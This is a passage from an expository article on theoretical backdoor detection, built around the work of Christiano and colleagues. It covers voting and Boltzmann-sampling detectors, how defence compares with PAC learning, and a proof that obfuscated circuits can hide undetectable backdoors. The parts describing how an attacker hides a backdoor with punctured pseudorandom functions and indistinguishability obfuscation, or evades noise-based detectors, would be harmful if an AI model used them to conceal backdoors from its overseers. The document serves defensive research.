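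The guarantee holds only on average over samples, and an unlucky sample can lead to many more errors. *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal* (Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2022) constructs versions of the algorithm whose average error is optimal but for which large errors are as likely as Markov's inequality permits. Markov's inequality is the crude bound that a non-negative quantity with average a reaches b with probability at most a/b. This doesn't affect the backdoor detector, because its proof uses only the average error.

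### Why the detector takes a vote

The oracle's labels come from f′, so on a tampered pair some of them may be wrong. But if f and f* agree on every input in the sample, the prediction strategy works as well as if nobody had tampered with the classifier.

A larger sample lowers the strategy's own error rate but is more likely to contain a changed answer. With 2,000 examples, the error rate is 0.5% and the chance of at least one changed answer is at most 2,000 × 0.0001 = 20%. With 20,000 examples, the error rate would fall to 0.05%, but that chance could be as high as 86%. With 200 examples, the chance would be at most 2%, but the error rate would be about 5%.

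A detector that relied on one prediction would do best with about 450 examples, and the two risks together could still make it lose 4.5% of its games. In general, its loss rate would be guaranteed only to stay below about √(2dε). To reduce this bound to a multiple of dε, Christiano and colleagues have the detector make many predictions, each from a fresh sample, and reject if more than half of them differ from f′(x′). Their proof adapts one from *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022), which used a similar vote to defend against poisoned training data.

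They set m to the whole number just above 1/(5ε), or 2,001 in the bank's case, so that each vote uses 2,000 examples. Much smaller samples would make the predictions needlessly inaccurate, while much larger ones would make the vote unreliable, since at roughly 6,900 examples half of the samples could contain a changed answer.

On an honest pair, every label is correct, so a vote is wrong only when the strategy mispredicts. The average share of wrong votes is at most d/m. The detector raises a false alarm only if more than half the votes are wrong, and by Markov's inequality this happens with probability at most 2d/m, or about 1%.

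On a tampered pair, a vote can go wrong for either of two reasons:

- **The sample contains a changed answer.** This has a probability of at most 1/5 for each vote.
- **The sample is clean but the strategy mispredicts f(x\*).** This has a probability of at most d/m on average over triggers.

The detector misses the trigger only if at least half the votes are wrong. In that case, either at least a quarter of all votes came from samples containing a changed answer, or at least a quarter were mispredictions.

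The votes use independent samples, so changed answers can rarely spoil a quarter of them when the expected share is at most a fifth. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far independent trials stray from their average, limits the probability with r votes to

exp(−2 · (1/4 − 1/5)² · r) = exp(−r/200).

With about 1,400 votes this is below 0.001, and the defender can make it as small as desired by adding votes.

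Extra votes don't protect against mispredictions, because all the votes concern the same input x*, and the strategy may get that input wrong on nearly every sample. We can therefore use only Markov's inequality, which bounds the chance that a quarter of the votes are mispredictions by 4d/m, or about 2%. The strategy can fail repeatedly in this way on the attacker's nine rare amounts. The answers on the other amounts carry no information about f(x*), and any sample that includes x* shows the changed answer, so 1,400 votes help the defender no more than one would.

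Averaging the two cases gives a loss of

½ · (2d/m) + ½ · (4d/m) = 3d/m,

plus half the exponential term. Since m is greater than 1/(5ε), 3d/m is less than 15dε, and enough votes make the exponential term smaller than the difference. For the bank, 1,400 votes guarantee a confidence of just over 0.984, and about 2,200 votes bring it to 0.985.

The bound on mispredictions depends on the trigger x* being random. The attacker chooses f before x* is known, so x* is a random input independent of f, and the error rate d/m applies to it. The attacker can still fit f* to x*, but this only affects which samples contain changed answers, and the limit ε keeps those samples rare for every valid f*.

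ARC describes the method as "distillation plus ensembling". Distillation means training a new model on an existing model's answers, and ensembling means combining several models. If ε is small compared with 1/d, the attacker has to choose a function that is "strange" for its class, and a model the defender relearns from a modest sample will usually be more normal.

The match with PAC learning comes from the number of examples the defender can safely use. A learner needs about d/α examples to reach an error of α. A defender can use about 1/ε examples before most samples of that size contain a changed answer, and a learner given that many has an error of about dε. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) summarises the theorem as an equivalence between PAC learnability and defendability without computational limits. Since d is always finite for n-bit inputs, the equivalence is about rates. The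 paper proves a defence for tasks with bounded VC dimension in its own model, where D is fixed and the attacker can choose the inputs. It notes that its definition and that of Christiano and colleagues are "a priori incomparable".

The theorem also implies that many classes can be defended. A class with R(n)-bit descriptions has d at most R(n), so the defender can always achieve high confidence when descriptions have polynomial length and ε is exponentially small. For example, suppose circuits have million-bit descriptions and 100-bit inputs, and the attacker can change the output on one input in 2¹⁰⁰. The voting detector then loses with probability at most about 10⁻²³. If such circuits are hard to defend in practice, it must be because defending them takes too much computation.

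### Running time and loose constants

The voting detector, as Christiano and colleagues construct it, runs in exponential time because its prediction strategy has to search over ways to orient the edges of the one-inclusion graph. For the five-range classifiers and 2,001 amounts, the graph has about 3 × 10²⁶ nodes, and each vote needs a new graph. A defender could find shortcuts for a class this simple, but the general method has none. If a class has a polynomial-time learner, the defender can use it instead of the prediction strategy.

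ARC thinks defences that need a lot of computation are still worth studying, because an approximation that needs less may work well. It gives the example of using stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, instead of an optimal learner.

The constants are also far from tight. In the bank's case, the theorem puts the best detector's probability of losing between 0.00045 and 0.015, a factor of 33. At ε = 0.01, the best confidence could be anywhere from 0.5, which is no defence, to 0.955, which is a fairly good one. Hanneke and colleagues also leave a large gap between their constants.

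Some of the gap comes from numbers chosen for convenience in the proof. If each vote used 2,900 examples, and the analysis allowed changed answers to spoil 30% of the votes and mispredictions another 20%, the constant would fall from 15 to about 12, but the detector would need tens of thousands of votes. A detector designed for one class can improve on the general bound by much more. For thresholds, a detector that accepts everything has a confidence of at least 1 − ε, compared with 1 − 15ε from the general bound.

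For large neural networks, the guarantee is useful only when ε is extremely small. If d is about equal to the number of parameters, the guarantee gives 99% confidence for a network with a billion parameters only if the attacker changes fewer than one answer in 1.5 trillion. Kaneko similarly considers a related sample bound loose at the scale of current language models because d is so large. ARC replies to this kind of worry that the detector itself works by learning, so if networks learn from fewer examples than the VC dimension suggests, the detector will also do better than its bound.

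### Drawing one classifier from the neighbourhood

Christiano and colleagues give a second detector that doesn't relearn the function from examples. Because f′ is close to f overall, the defender looks at other classifiers near f′, draws one of them, and checks whether it gives the same answer on x′. The authors compare this to squinting. (The proof is in the full version of the paper, and Christiano and colleagues omit it from the conference version for length.)

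The neighbourhood has to be small enough that most classifiers in it agree with f on most inputs, and wide enough that the neighbourhoods of f and f* are nearly the same. If they differed much, the attacker could move the neighbourhood by choosing f*. The defender meets both requirements with a Boltzmann distribution, which in physics makes high-energy states exponentially less likely than low-energy ones. Here the energy is the share of inputs on which two classifiers disagree.

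Write |h − f| for the probability that h and f disagree on an input drawn from D. The defender starts with a prior P, which assigns a weight to each classifier in F, and reweights it around f:

Q_f(h) is proportional to P(h) · exp(−m|h − f|).

The number m now controls how tightly the distribution concentrates around f. It still resembles a sample size, because exp(−m|h − f|) is roughly the probability that h and f agree on m random inputs. The detector draws one h from Q_f′, accepts if h(x′) = f′(x′), and rejects otherwise. It makes the right decision whenever h(x′) = f(x′).

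Claim A.5 in the paper limits how far the attacker can shift this distribution. For all classifiers f, f′ and h in F,

Q_f′(h) ≤ exp(2m|f − f′|) · Q_f(h).

By the triangle inequality, moving the centre from f to f′ changes the distance to any h by at most |f − f′|, so the unnormalised weight of h grows by a factor of at most exp(m|f − f′|). The sum of all the weights, which the defender divides by, shrinks by at most the same factor. The normalised weight of h therefore grows by a factor of at most exp(2m|f − f′|).

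Lemma A.6 turns this into a bound on the detector's errors:

Pr[h(x′) ≠ f(x′)] ≤ exp(2mε) · (average of |h − f| for h drawn from Q_f).

Claim A.5 implies that, for any valid f* and any trigger x*, a classifier drawn from Q_f* is at most exp(2mε) times as likely to disagree with f on x* as one drawn from Q_f. This holds even though the attacker fitted f* to x*. Q_f doesn't depend on x*, because the attacker committed to f before the trigger was drawn. So for h drawn from Q_f, the probability that h and f disagree on x*, averaged over a random trigger, is the average distance between them.

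A larger m brings h closer to f but makes the distribution easier to shift. Christiano and colleagues take m = 1/ε, which makes the factor exp(2mε) equal to e², or about 7.4. If m were ten times larger, the factor would be almost 500 million. If m were ten times smaller, it would be only 1.2, but h would typically be about ten times further from f.

To check this on the attacker's nine rare amounts again, let P give equal weight to the 1,024 fixed classifiers, and let m = 10,000. Disagreeing with f′ on one rare amount multiplies a classifier's weight by e⁻¹, or 0.37, so a random h disagrees with f′ on any given rare amount with probability 0.37/1.37, or 27%. The detector therefore rejects 27% of both honest and tampered pairs with a rare amount, which is no better than guessing. On the common amount s, disagreement would multiply the weight by e⁻⁹⁹⁹¹, so the detector practically always accepts.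 It wins with probability 0.99955, the best possible against this attacker, but still misses 73% of the valid triggers.

### The prior and the extra logarithm

How close Q_f stays to f depends on the prior. Suppose P gives f a weight of 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰ and puts half its weight on a classifier that disagrees with f on 10% of inputs. With m = 10,000, that classifier has a weight of ½e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, while f has only about e⁻¹³⁸⁶. Unless other classifiers close to f have more prior weight, Q_f will nearly always return the classifier that disagrees with f, and its average error will be about 10%.

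The average distance between h and f is at most 1/m times the average of ln(1/w), where w is the total prior weight of the classifiers that label m random inputs the same way as f. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a class of VC dimension d can label m inputs in at most (em/d)ᵈ ways. A prior that spreads its weight well over these labellings therefore keeps the average distance to at most about (d/m) · ln(em/d).

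If f is drawn at random from P, any P gives a bound of this size on average. Christiano and colleagues construct two priors to cover an f chosen by the attacker. The first maximizes the entropy of the labels of m random inputs. To sample from the second, the defender draws m random inputs, picks one of their possible labellings uniformly at random, and takes any classifier that produces it. Both priors depend on D, so a defender who doesn't know D has to estimate it from the oracle's samples.

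With m = 1/ε, either prior gives a confidence of at least

1 − O(dε · log(1/(dε)))

whenever ε is at most 1/(2d). This has the same form as the voting detector's guarantee except for the logarithm, which is about 6.9 in the bank's case. The paper leaves the constant unspecified, but for the maximum-entropy prior the formula above is enough to work out an example. The average distance is at most 0.0079, so the false-alarm rate is at most 0.8% and the miss rate at most 7.4 times that, or 5.8%. The resulting confidence is at least 0.967, compared with 0.985 for the voting detector.

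The logarithm arises because the Boltzmann distribution never "fully updates", as Christiano and colleagues put it. A learner that sees f's correct answer on an input can discard every function that gets it wrong, but the Boltzmann distribution only reduces the weight of those functions. In some classes, very many functions lie at about the same small distance from f. Each has little weight, but together they outweigh f. Christiano and colleagues use such a class to show that no choice of prior removes the logarithm from a bound based on Lemma A.6.

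A defender who doubts the prior can test it on the classifier at hand. Drawing many classifiers from Q_f′ shows how often they disagree with f′, and by Claim A.5, classifiers drawn from Q_f can't disagree with f much more often. If the average disagreement with f′ is 0.1%, then with m = 1/ε the average disagreement between Q_f and f is at most 7.4 × (0.1% + 0.01%), or about 0.8%. The prior may be good enough for this function even if it is poor for others in the class.

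### Why the second detector may be more practical

Christiano and colleagues think this approach is more promising for catching real backdoors, although its guarantee is weaker. The detector needs only one draw from Q_f′, while the voting detector relearns the function about 1,400 times in the bank's case, a number that grows with log(1/(dε)). The defender may not have to relearn the function from scratch at all. For a neural network, h could be f′ with random Gaussian noise added to its weights, a technique Dziugaite and Roy used in 2017 to calculate bounds on how well networks generalise.

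The method might also catch faults outside the game's assumptions. The distribution Q_f changes little when f changes slightly, so it may disagree with f on an input where f behaves unusually for a function in its class. The method might therefore detect a backdoor that was already in the original function, although this would count as a false alarm in the game.

None of this follows from the theorem, which covers only exact draws from the Boltzmann distribution. Sampling from that distribution may take a great deal of computation, since it involves weighing every classifier in the class. Adding Gaussian noise takes little computation but lacks the property the proof needs. Claim A.5 relies on f and f* behaving similarly, and two networks can give the same answers on nearly every input while having completely different weights. The attacker could choose the weights of f* so that small changes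 leave the backdoor intact. A defender who searches near those weights would then find classifiers that share the backdoor, and would accept the trigger.

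## Efficient defence is no harder than efficient learning, and sometimes easier

The voting detector works for every class, but its search for a prediction takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues therefore also ask what a detector can achieve in polynomial time. Their Definition 5.1 calls a class F efficiently defendable if there is a polynomial p such that, for every δ > 0 and every ε > 0 with

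ε < 1/p(n, 1/δ),

a detector that runs in time polynomial in n and 1/δ wins the game with probability at least 1 − δ. The functions in F must also have descriptions of polynomial length R(n).

Without the condition on ε, almost no class would qualify, because even a detector with unlimited time fails when the attacker can change too many answers. A halfspace, for example, might approve a loan if a weighted sum of the n entries on the application reaches some cut-off. The class of halfspaces has VC dimension n + 1, so with 100 entries d is 101, and no detector wins with probability above 1 − 50ε. Reaching 99% confidence therefore requires ε to be at most 0.0002. Keeping ε below an inverse polynomial avoids this problem, because d is at most R(n) and a defender with unlimited computing time can reach confidence 1 − δ once ε is below δ/(15R(n)).

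The limit ε is different from the error parameter α of PAC learning, which most textbooks also write as ε. A smaller ε makes the defender's task easier because it restricts the attacker more, whereas a smaller α makes the learner's task harder because it demands greater accuracy. A PAC learner has to work for every α, but it may take longer as α shrinks. Although a detector only has to work when ε is below the threshold, its running time can't grow as ε shrinks. If it could, a detector given ε = 2⁻¹⁰⁰ would have time to run the classifier on every 100-bit input.

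### Putting a learner inside the detector

Every efficiently PAC learnable class is efficiently defendable (Corollary 5.2 in the paper). The proof keeps the voting detector and replaces its slow prediction strategy with the PAC learner. For each vote, the defender draws a fresh sample labelled by f′, runs the learner on it to get a hypothesis h, and uses h(x′) as the prediction.

The defender sets both of the learner's parameters, α and β, to δ/12. The learner outputs a bad hypothesis with probability at most δ/12, and a good hypothesis is wrong on a random input with probability at most δ/12, so the prediction is wrong with probability at most δ/6. Let M be the number of examples the learner uses, which is polynomial in n and 1/δ. The defender takes p = 5M, so ε is below 1/(5M) and a sample of M examples contains a changed answer with probability below 1/5, as in the original detector. The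 number of votes r is the smallest integer above 200 · ln(1/δ), which is 922 for δ = 0.01.

The rest of the calculation is the same as before, with δ/6 in place of d/m. The false-alarm rate is at most 2 · δ/6 = δ/3. The miss rate is at most 4 · δ/6 = 2δ/3 plus the exponential term exp(−r/200), which is itself below δ. The detector's probability of losing is therefore less than

½ · δ/3 + ½ · (2δ/3 + δ) = δ.

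The learner also stays within its time limit on tampered pairs, because f* belongs to F and so the labels always come from a function it can learn.

For conjunctions of 100 bits and δ = 0.01, the sample bound for consistent learners gives M = 140,342. The detector therefore works if the attacker changes at most about one answer in 702,000, and it uses about 129 million examples in total. At the same confidence, the slow detector tolerates at least about one changed answer in 237,000, because a class of 3¹⁰⁰ functions can't shatter more than 158 points. The first detector runs in polynomial time, but the fraction of changed answers it tolerates is at most about a third of what the slow one does.

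The defender can also prove the corollary without voting. A detector that learns a single hypothesis, with α = β = δ/4, has an error rate of δ/2 and a probability of at most Mε of drawing a spoiled sample. If ε is below δ/M, it loses with probability less than δ, which is enough for the proof. For the same conjunctions it uses only 46,342 examples, but the guarantee holds only if the attacker changes fewer than one answer in 4.6 million. Voting tolerates nearly seven times as much tampering but needs about 2,800 times as many examples.

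### Classes with efficient learners

Servedio surveys the classes with known efficient learners. He credits the learners for conjunctions to Valiant (1984), for decision lists to Rivest (1987), and for halfspaces to Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth (1989). By the corollary, all the classes in this table are efficiently defendable if k is fixed.

| Class | What the function computes | How the learner finds a fit | Time | Source |
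|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions | whether certain bits all have certain values | crosses out every condition that a positive example violates | polynomial in n | Servedio, Theorem 1 |
| k-CNF | an AND of ORs, each with at most k conditions | does the same, treating each OR as one condition | n^O(k) | Servedio, Theorem 2 |
| k-term DNF | an OR of at most k conjunctions | rewrites the problem as k-CNF | n^O(k) | Servedio, Theorem 2 |
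| k-decision lists | a chain of if-then-else rules, each testing up to k bits | builds the list greedily | n^O(k) | Servedio, Theorem 3 |
| Parities | whether an odd number of selected bits are 1 | solves linear equations by Gaussian elimination | polynomial in n | Servedio, discussion before Theorem 5 |
| Halfspaces | whether a weighted sum reaches a cut-off | solves linear inequalities by linear programming | polynomial in n | Servedio, Theorem 6 |

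The learner for k-term DNF returns a k-CNF formula h, which may not be equivalent to any k-term DNF. The detector can still use h, because it only compares h(x′) with f′(x′). The hypothesis has to be quick to evaluate but doesn't have to belong to F.

For parities, whether the attacker has a valid backdoor depends on the attacker's choice of D. Two different parities disagree on exactly half of all strings, so if D is uniform and ε is below 1/2, the attacker has no valid backdoor, and a detector that accepts everything always wins. But the attacker can choose a D that nearly always returns the all-zero string and occasionally returns a string with a single 1. Among the strings D can return, adding the seventh bit to the parity changes the answer only on the one whose seventh bit is 1, so the attacker has valid backdoors and the defender needs the learner.

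The corollary is weaker for classes whose best known learner is slow. For DNF formulas with s terms, Servedio reports a running time of 2 to the power of about n^(1/3) · log s. The same construction would give a detector that takes about as long, which may still be useful but is too slow to meet the definition of efficient defence.

### Defenders who answer their own queries

Some classes have no known efficient learner from random examples alone, but can be learned efficiently if the learner can also make membership queries, which return the value of f on inputs it chooses. Servedio's examples include k-juntas, functions that depend on only k of their n bits. The best distribution-free learners without queries take about nᵏ steps. A learner with queries can find the relevant bits by binary search, and runs in time polynomial in n and 2ᵏ. For n = 1,000 and k = 10, nᵏ is 10³⁰ and 2ᵏ is 1,024.

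A white-box defender can answer membership queries by running f′. Polynomial-size decision trees can be learned with such queries under the uniform distribution, so Christiano and colleagues conclude that these trees are efficiently defendable under the same distribution. They say the proof of Corollary 5.2 carries over.

The paper doesn't state what this step requires, but it can be worked out from the proof. The answers to the queries come from f′, which may be the backdoored function. A random example lands on a changed answer with probability at most ε because it comes from D. The same bound holds for any query whose own distribution is D. The queries may depend on one another in any way, because the probability that at least one of q queries hits a changed answer is still at most qε. They may also depend on earlier answers. A run on f* is identical to a run on f until the first query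 where the two functions differ, so it is enough to consider the queries the learner would make on f. If no input is more than k times as likely to be a given query as it is to be drawn from D, the bound becomes kqε, which is still small enough when k is polynomial.

The learner for decision trees meets this condition. It uses the Goldreich-Levin algorithm, which queries pairs of strings that share some bits and have the rest drawn independently. The two strings in a pair are correlated, but each is uniformly random.

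Many other learners don't meet the condition. One example is the standard learner for monotone DNF formulas, which are ORs of ANDs without negations. The learner starts from an input with answer 1 and "walks down the hypercube", changing 1s to 0s one at a time as long as the answer stays 1. It ends on an input with very few 1s, which may almost never occur under D. An attacker can change answers there while using almost none of the limit ε.

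For example, a loan form might have one box for "owns a home" and another for "does not own a home", and real applicants tick exactly one. If every question has a pair of boxes like this, any DNF formula about the original answers can be rewritten as a monotone DNF formula about the boxes. Servedio uses this translation to explain why monotone DNF is essentially as hard to learn from random examples as general DNF. The argument fails for learners that can make queries, because they can ask about forms with both boxes ticked.

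The translation also works in the defendability game. A defender who receives a general DNF formula can rewrite it in terms of boxes and pass it to a detector for monotone DNF. Rewriting doesn't change which applicants the original and backdoored formulas disagree on, so an ε-valid backdoor stays ε-valid. An efficient defence for polynomial-size monotone DNF under every D would therefore also defend all polynomial-size DNF formulas, for which there is no known efficient learner. The efficient query learner for monotone DNF doesn't provide such a defence, because it may query contradictory forms, where the attacker can change answers without affecting ε-validity.

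An artificial class shows that learning with queries can be easy while defence is infeasible. Christiano and colleagues prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that polynomial-size circuits aren't efficiently defendable. Each function in the artificial class is such a circuit C with one extra input bit. When the extra bit is 0, the function returns C's answer on the remaining bits. When it is 1, the function reads the remaining bits as a number i and returns the i-th bit of C's description. A learner with queries can read out the whole description and so learn the function exactly. But if the extra bit is always 0 under D, the defence game is the same as for circuits. Queries wouldn't help the defender, who already has the backdoored circuit they would reveal.

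Goldwasser and colleagues found a similar limit in their 2024 model. They conclude that a repair method that has to work for every distribution can't in general be faster than learning from random samples. They had expected repair to be easier than learning from scratch because the defender can query the suspect function, but in the worst case these queries don't make learning easier, even if nobody has tampered with the function.

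### Random functions are easy to defend but hard to learn

The converse of Corollary 5.2 is false, at least in the random oracle model. In this model, every program can call the same public function RAND, which returns a uniformly random bit for each input string. Christiano and colleagues define one classifier for each n-bit key K:

f_K(x) = RAND(K followed by x).

Evaluating a function in the class takes one call to RAND, and functions with different keys call it on different strings, so the class behaves like 2ⁿ independent random functions. By Theorem 5.3, with overwhelming probability over the choice of RAND, this class is efficiently defendable but not efficiently PAC learnable.

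The detector accepts everything, and it wins because the attacker almost never has a valid move. For n = 10, there are 1,024 functions on 1,024 inputs, and any two of them disagree on about 512 inputs. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that any of the 523,776 pairs disagrees on fewer than a quarter of the inputs is at most about 10⁻⁵⁰. So if D is uniform and ε is below 1/4, almost certainly no function in the class can serve as a backdoored version of another.

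The attacker may choose a less even D, so the proof weights each input by its probability under D. Only inputs with probability at most ε can be triggers for a valid backdoor. If these have a total probability of 2δ or less, the detector loses with probability at most δ. If their total probability is larger, it is spread over many inputs, and two random functions are very unlikely to agree on nearly all of it. For n = 100, δ = 0.01 and ε = 1/20,000, the probability that any two of the functions are within ε of each other is below 10⁻²⁶ by the paper's bound.

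This calculation treats D as fixed before RAND is drawn, but the attacker knows the functions and can choose D based on them. For example, it could pick two functions and put most of D's probability on inputs where they agree. The theorem still holds, but the proof needs a step that the paper omits.

Suppose that, for some f and D, the attacker has a valid f* for more than a 2δ share of triggers. Draw 4n of these triggers at random, and take the attacker's f* for each one. If ε is below δ/(8n²), then with positive probability each f* disagrees with f on its own trigger and agrees with f on all the others, so some set of functions and triggers must have this pattern. But the pattern determines 16n² answers, which are independent coin tosses, so any particular choice of functions and triggers produces it with probability 2^(−16n²). There are at most 2^(8n² + n) choices, so for n = 10 the probability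 that the pattern occurs anywhere is at most 2⁻⁷⁹⁰. This bound covers every D at once, so the attacker gains nothing by choosing D last.

The learner's difficulty is entirely computational. For n = 100, a learner with unlimited time needs only 283 examples to have at least a 3/4 chance of finding a function that is right on at least three quarters of inputs, which it can do by trying every key until one fits the examples. Christiano and colleagues show that 1.5ⁿ steps aren't enough. A learner that takes T steps can output at most about 2ᵀ different hypotheses. A random function is so unlikely to agree with any one of them on three quarters of the inputs that almost certainly none of them will.

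This count applies only to hypotheses that don't call RAND. A hypothesis that calls RAND with the right key would be perfect, so the argument must also cover learners that search for the key. In 1.5¹⁰⁰ steps, or about 4 × 10¹⁷, a learner can try fewer than one in a trillion of the 2¹⁰⁰ keys. Until it calls RAND with the right key, the examples it has seen carry no information about the answers on other inputs. The defender doesn't have to search for the key, because it is part of the description of f′.

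The result also holds without a random oracle if the class uses a fixed table of random bits. But for n = 100 the table would have 2²⁰⁰ entries, so nobody could evaluate the functions efficiently.

### The objection that the defence is trivial

A detector that accepts everything succeeds here only because the class contains no valid backdoors, which Christiano and colleagues themselves call unsatisfying. They therefore enlarge the class so that the attacker has a backdoor for every trigger. Each function in the enlarged class is built from a random function g from the old class, one special input a, and a bit y. It returns y on a and g(x) on every other input x.

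Suppose D is uniform. The attacker starts with any g, a and y, and waits for the trigger x*. It then moves the special case from a to x* and sets the new bit to the opposite of f(x*). The new function differs from f only on x* and possibly on a, so it is valid whenever ε is at least 2/2ⁿ. A detector that accepts everything would now miss every trigger.

The defender can win by reading the description and rejecting x′ if it is the special input a. On an honest pair, x′ is random and equals a with probability 2⁻ⁿ. On a tampered pair, the attacker can avoid the test only by removing a special case that was already there. This requires x* to equal a, which also has probability 2⁻ⁿ. If D isn't uniform, the defender should reject the special input only when it is also rare in the oracle's samples, as with indicator functions.

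Adding one special case to a random function doesn't make it easier to learn, so the class still has no efficient learner. The defender only needs to make one comparison and check for rarity. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the example is contrived. It requires the attacker to write the function in a format that makes the special case explicit.

### Replacing randomness with pseudorandomness

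Conjecture 5.4 states that if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to invert), then some class whose functions can all be evaluated in polynomial time is efficiently defendable but not efficiently PAC learnable. This separation would not rely on the random oracle or the enormous table. Cryptographers can use any one-way function to build a pseudorandom function, which is a family of efficiently computable functions, each with a short key. No polynomial-time tester without the key can tell a randomly chosen member of the family from a truly random function.

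Pseudorandom functions can't be learned efficiently. A successful learner would predict answers it hadn't seen, which is impossible for a truly random function, so it could be used to distinguish pseudorandom functions from random ones. Showing that pseudorandom functions can be defended is harder, because the argument for random functions needs nearly all pairs of functions to be far apart. Pseudorandomness only guarantees that a function looks random when its key is chosen at random and the tester doesn't know it. In the defendability game the attacker chooses both keys, and a family can be pseudorandom even if some keys give almost identical functions.

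A family with this weakness is easy to build from any pseudorandom function G_K by adding a random n-bit string z to the key and flipping the output on input z. A tester who doesn't know z will almost never query it, so the new family is still pseudorandom. But the attacker can start with the key (K, z) and switch to (K, x*), which changes the outputs only on z and x*. The defender could catch this change by reading z from the key, but other families might hide the similarity between two keys much better.

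Christiano and colleagues think that adapting the proof "might not be too challenging". The counting argument for an arbitrary D partly supports this, since it involves only about 16n² answers at a time and so doesn't need complete randomness. Some hash functions with polynomial-length descriptions provide that much independence, but they aren't designed to be hard to learn, so a proof would need a family with both properties.

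The conjecture appears to be open as of October 2026. Christiano and colleagues still state it as a conjecture in the 2025 conference version. Kaneko cites their work in an October 2026 preprint but studies a different question, in which backdoors enter through the labels of training data.

### The search for a natural class

Christiano and colleagues also regard finding a natural class that separates defence from learning as a central challenge for later research. Decision trees have a very fast defence under the uniform distribution, but they don't yet qualify because the researchers know of no proof that efficient learning from random examples is impossible in that setting.

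Their candidate is the class of polynomial-size Boolean circuits of logarithmic depth, meaning that the longest path from an input to the output grows only in proportion to log n. These circuits compute the same functions as polynomial-size Boolean formulas. Kearns and Valiant showed that an efficient PAC learner for this class could be used to compute discrete cube roots, which are cube roots modulo the product of two large secret primes. Cryptographers believe this is infeasible for anyone who doesn't know the primes. The fastest learner that Servedio reports for formulas of size s takes about n^(√s) steps.

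Under a standard assumption, these shallow circuits therefore cannot be learned efficiently. To separate defence from learning, they would also need an efficient detector, and Question 7.1 in the paper is whether one exists. Such a detector could not work by relearning the function, so it would have to use the circuit's description in some other way.

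## Obfuscated circuits cannot be defended efficiently

Christiano and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, the class of polynomial-size Boolean circuits with no depth limit is not efficiently defendable (Theorem 5.5). The proof assumes that one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) both exist.

The attacker makes D uniform and changes the answer on a single input, so ε = 2⁻ⁿ. For any polynomial p, no polynomial-time detector can guarantee a winning probability of 1/2 + 1/p(n) as n grows, so an efficient defender can do little better than guess. With δ = 1/4, an efficient defence would have to win 75% of games once ε fell below some inverse polynomial in n. Since 2⁻ⁿ eventually falls below every inverse polynomial, this requirement applies here for large n, but the theorem rules out even a detector that keeps winning 51% of games.

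The attack resembles the earlier example of random functions with one special input, where the defender won by reading that input in the description. Here the attacker makes the same kind of change but hides it.

### Pseudorandom functions and punctured keys

The attacker starts from a pseudorandom function C_K with an n-bit key K and a one-bit output. *Unconditional Quantum PAC Learning Advantage in the Large Error Regime* (2026) sketches the standard way to build one. A one-way function yields a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random string (a seed) into a longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from a random one. A generator that doubles the length turns one seed into two. Applying it to each of those gives four, and n rounds give a binary tree with 2ⁿ leaves. The key K is the seed at the root. The bits of the input select a path down the tree, and the function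 returns one bit of the seed at the end. For n = 100, the whole tree is too large to write out, but each evaluation takes only 100 steps.

Some pseudorandom functions also let the key's owner puncture it at an input x*. The punctured key can be used to compute C_K everywhere except at x*. To an efficient algorithm that has only x* and the punctured key, the bit C_K(x*) looks like a fair coin toss. Christiano and colleagues credit three groups of cryptographers with observing, in 2013 and 2014, that such functions can be built from one-way functions.

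In the tree, the punctured key consists of the seeds that branch off the path to x*. For three-bit inputs and x* = 101, these are the seeds at positions 0, 11 and 100. The first leads to four leaves, the second leads to two, and the third is a leaf, so the punctured key covers seven of the eight inputs. The generator only derives child seeds from their parents, so these seeds don't help find the one at 101.

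### Indistinguishability obfuscation

An obfuscator rewrites a circuit without changing its output on any input. It achieves indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) if, for any two circuits of the same size that agree on every input, no efficient algorithm can distinguish an obfuscation of one from an obfuscation of the other. The size condition is easy to meet by padding the smaller circuit with gates that do nothing.

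This guarantee is narrower than the word "obfuscation" suggests. It hides which of two equivalent circuits was the starting point, but not necessarily any particular secret inside a circuit. With unlimited time, an obfuscator could list all circuits of the given size in alphabetical order and output the first one that computes the same function, so equivalent circuits of the same size would have identical obfuscations. It is much harder to achieve iO in polynomial time.

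The guarantee also applies only to circuits that agree on every input, but the attacker needs f and f* to disagree on the trigger. Christiano and colleagues solve this problem with a third circuit, f̃, which behaves like f but has the same internal structure as f*.

| Circuit, before obfuscation | Key inside it | Answer on x* |
|---|---|---|
| f | the full key K | C_K(x*), computed from K |
| f̃ | K punctured at x* | C_K(x*), written in as a constant |
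| f* | K punctured at x* | 1 − C_K(x*), written in as a constant |

All three return C_K(x) on every other input x. The attacker draws K at random, obfuscates the first circuit to get f, waits for x*, and then obfuscates the third circuit to get f*. The circuit f̃ is used only in the proof.

### The chain of pairs

The proof connects the honest pair to the tampered pair in three steps:

(f, x) ≈ (f, x*) ≈ (f̃, x*) ≈ (f*, x*).

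The symbol ≈ means that no polynomial-time algorithm can tell the two pairs apart with more than a negligible advantage. Cryptographers call this kind of proof a hybrid argument.

**From (f, x) to (f, x\*).** These two pairs have exactly the same distribution, because x and x\* are both uniformly random and independent of f. This step needs no cryptography, but it does need the trigger to be random. That requirement usually restricts the attacker, but it does not hinder this one. If the attacker always used the all-zero string, for example, the detector could recognise the trigger without looking at the circuit.

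**From (f, x\*) to (f̃, x\*).** The circuits behind f and f̃ agree on every input, including x\*, so iO makes their obfuscations indistinguishable. This holds even though the detector knows x\*, because the iO guarantee also applies to algorithms that have information about the original circuits.

**From (f̃, x\*) to (f\*, x\*).** These circuits differ only in the constant for x\*, so this step relies on puncturing. Suppose a detector could tell them apart. Someone with x\*, the punctured key and a mystery bit could write that bit into the circuit, obfuscate the result and run the detector on it. The detector would always receive f̃ if the bit were C_K(x\*), but would receive f̃ or f\* with equal probability if the bit were a coin toss. Its behaviour would therefore help distinguish C_K(x\*) from a coin toss, which puncturing rules out. This step needs an efficient obfuscator because the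 test would otherwise take too long.

The steps also give an explicit bound. If no efficient algorithm can break the obfuscator with advantage above a, or the punctured function with advantage above b, then the detector accepts the honest pair at most a + 2b more often than the tampered pair. The 2 appears because a coin toss yields f* only half the time. The detector's chance of winning is therefore at most

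1/2 + a/2 + b,

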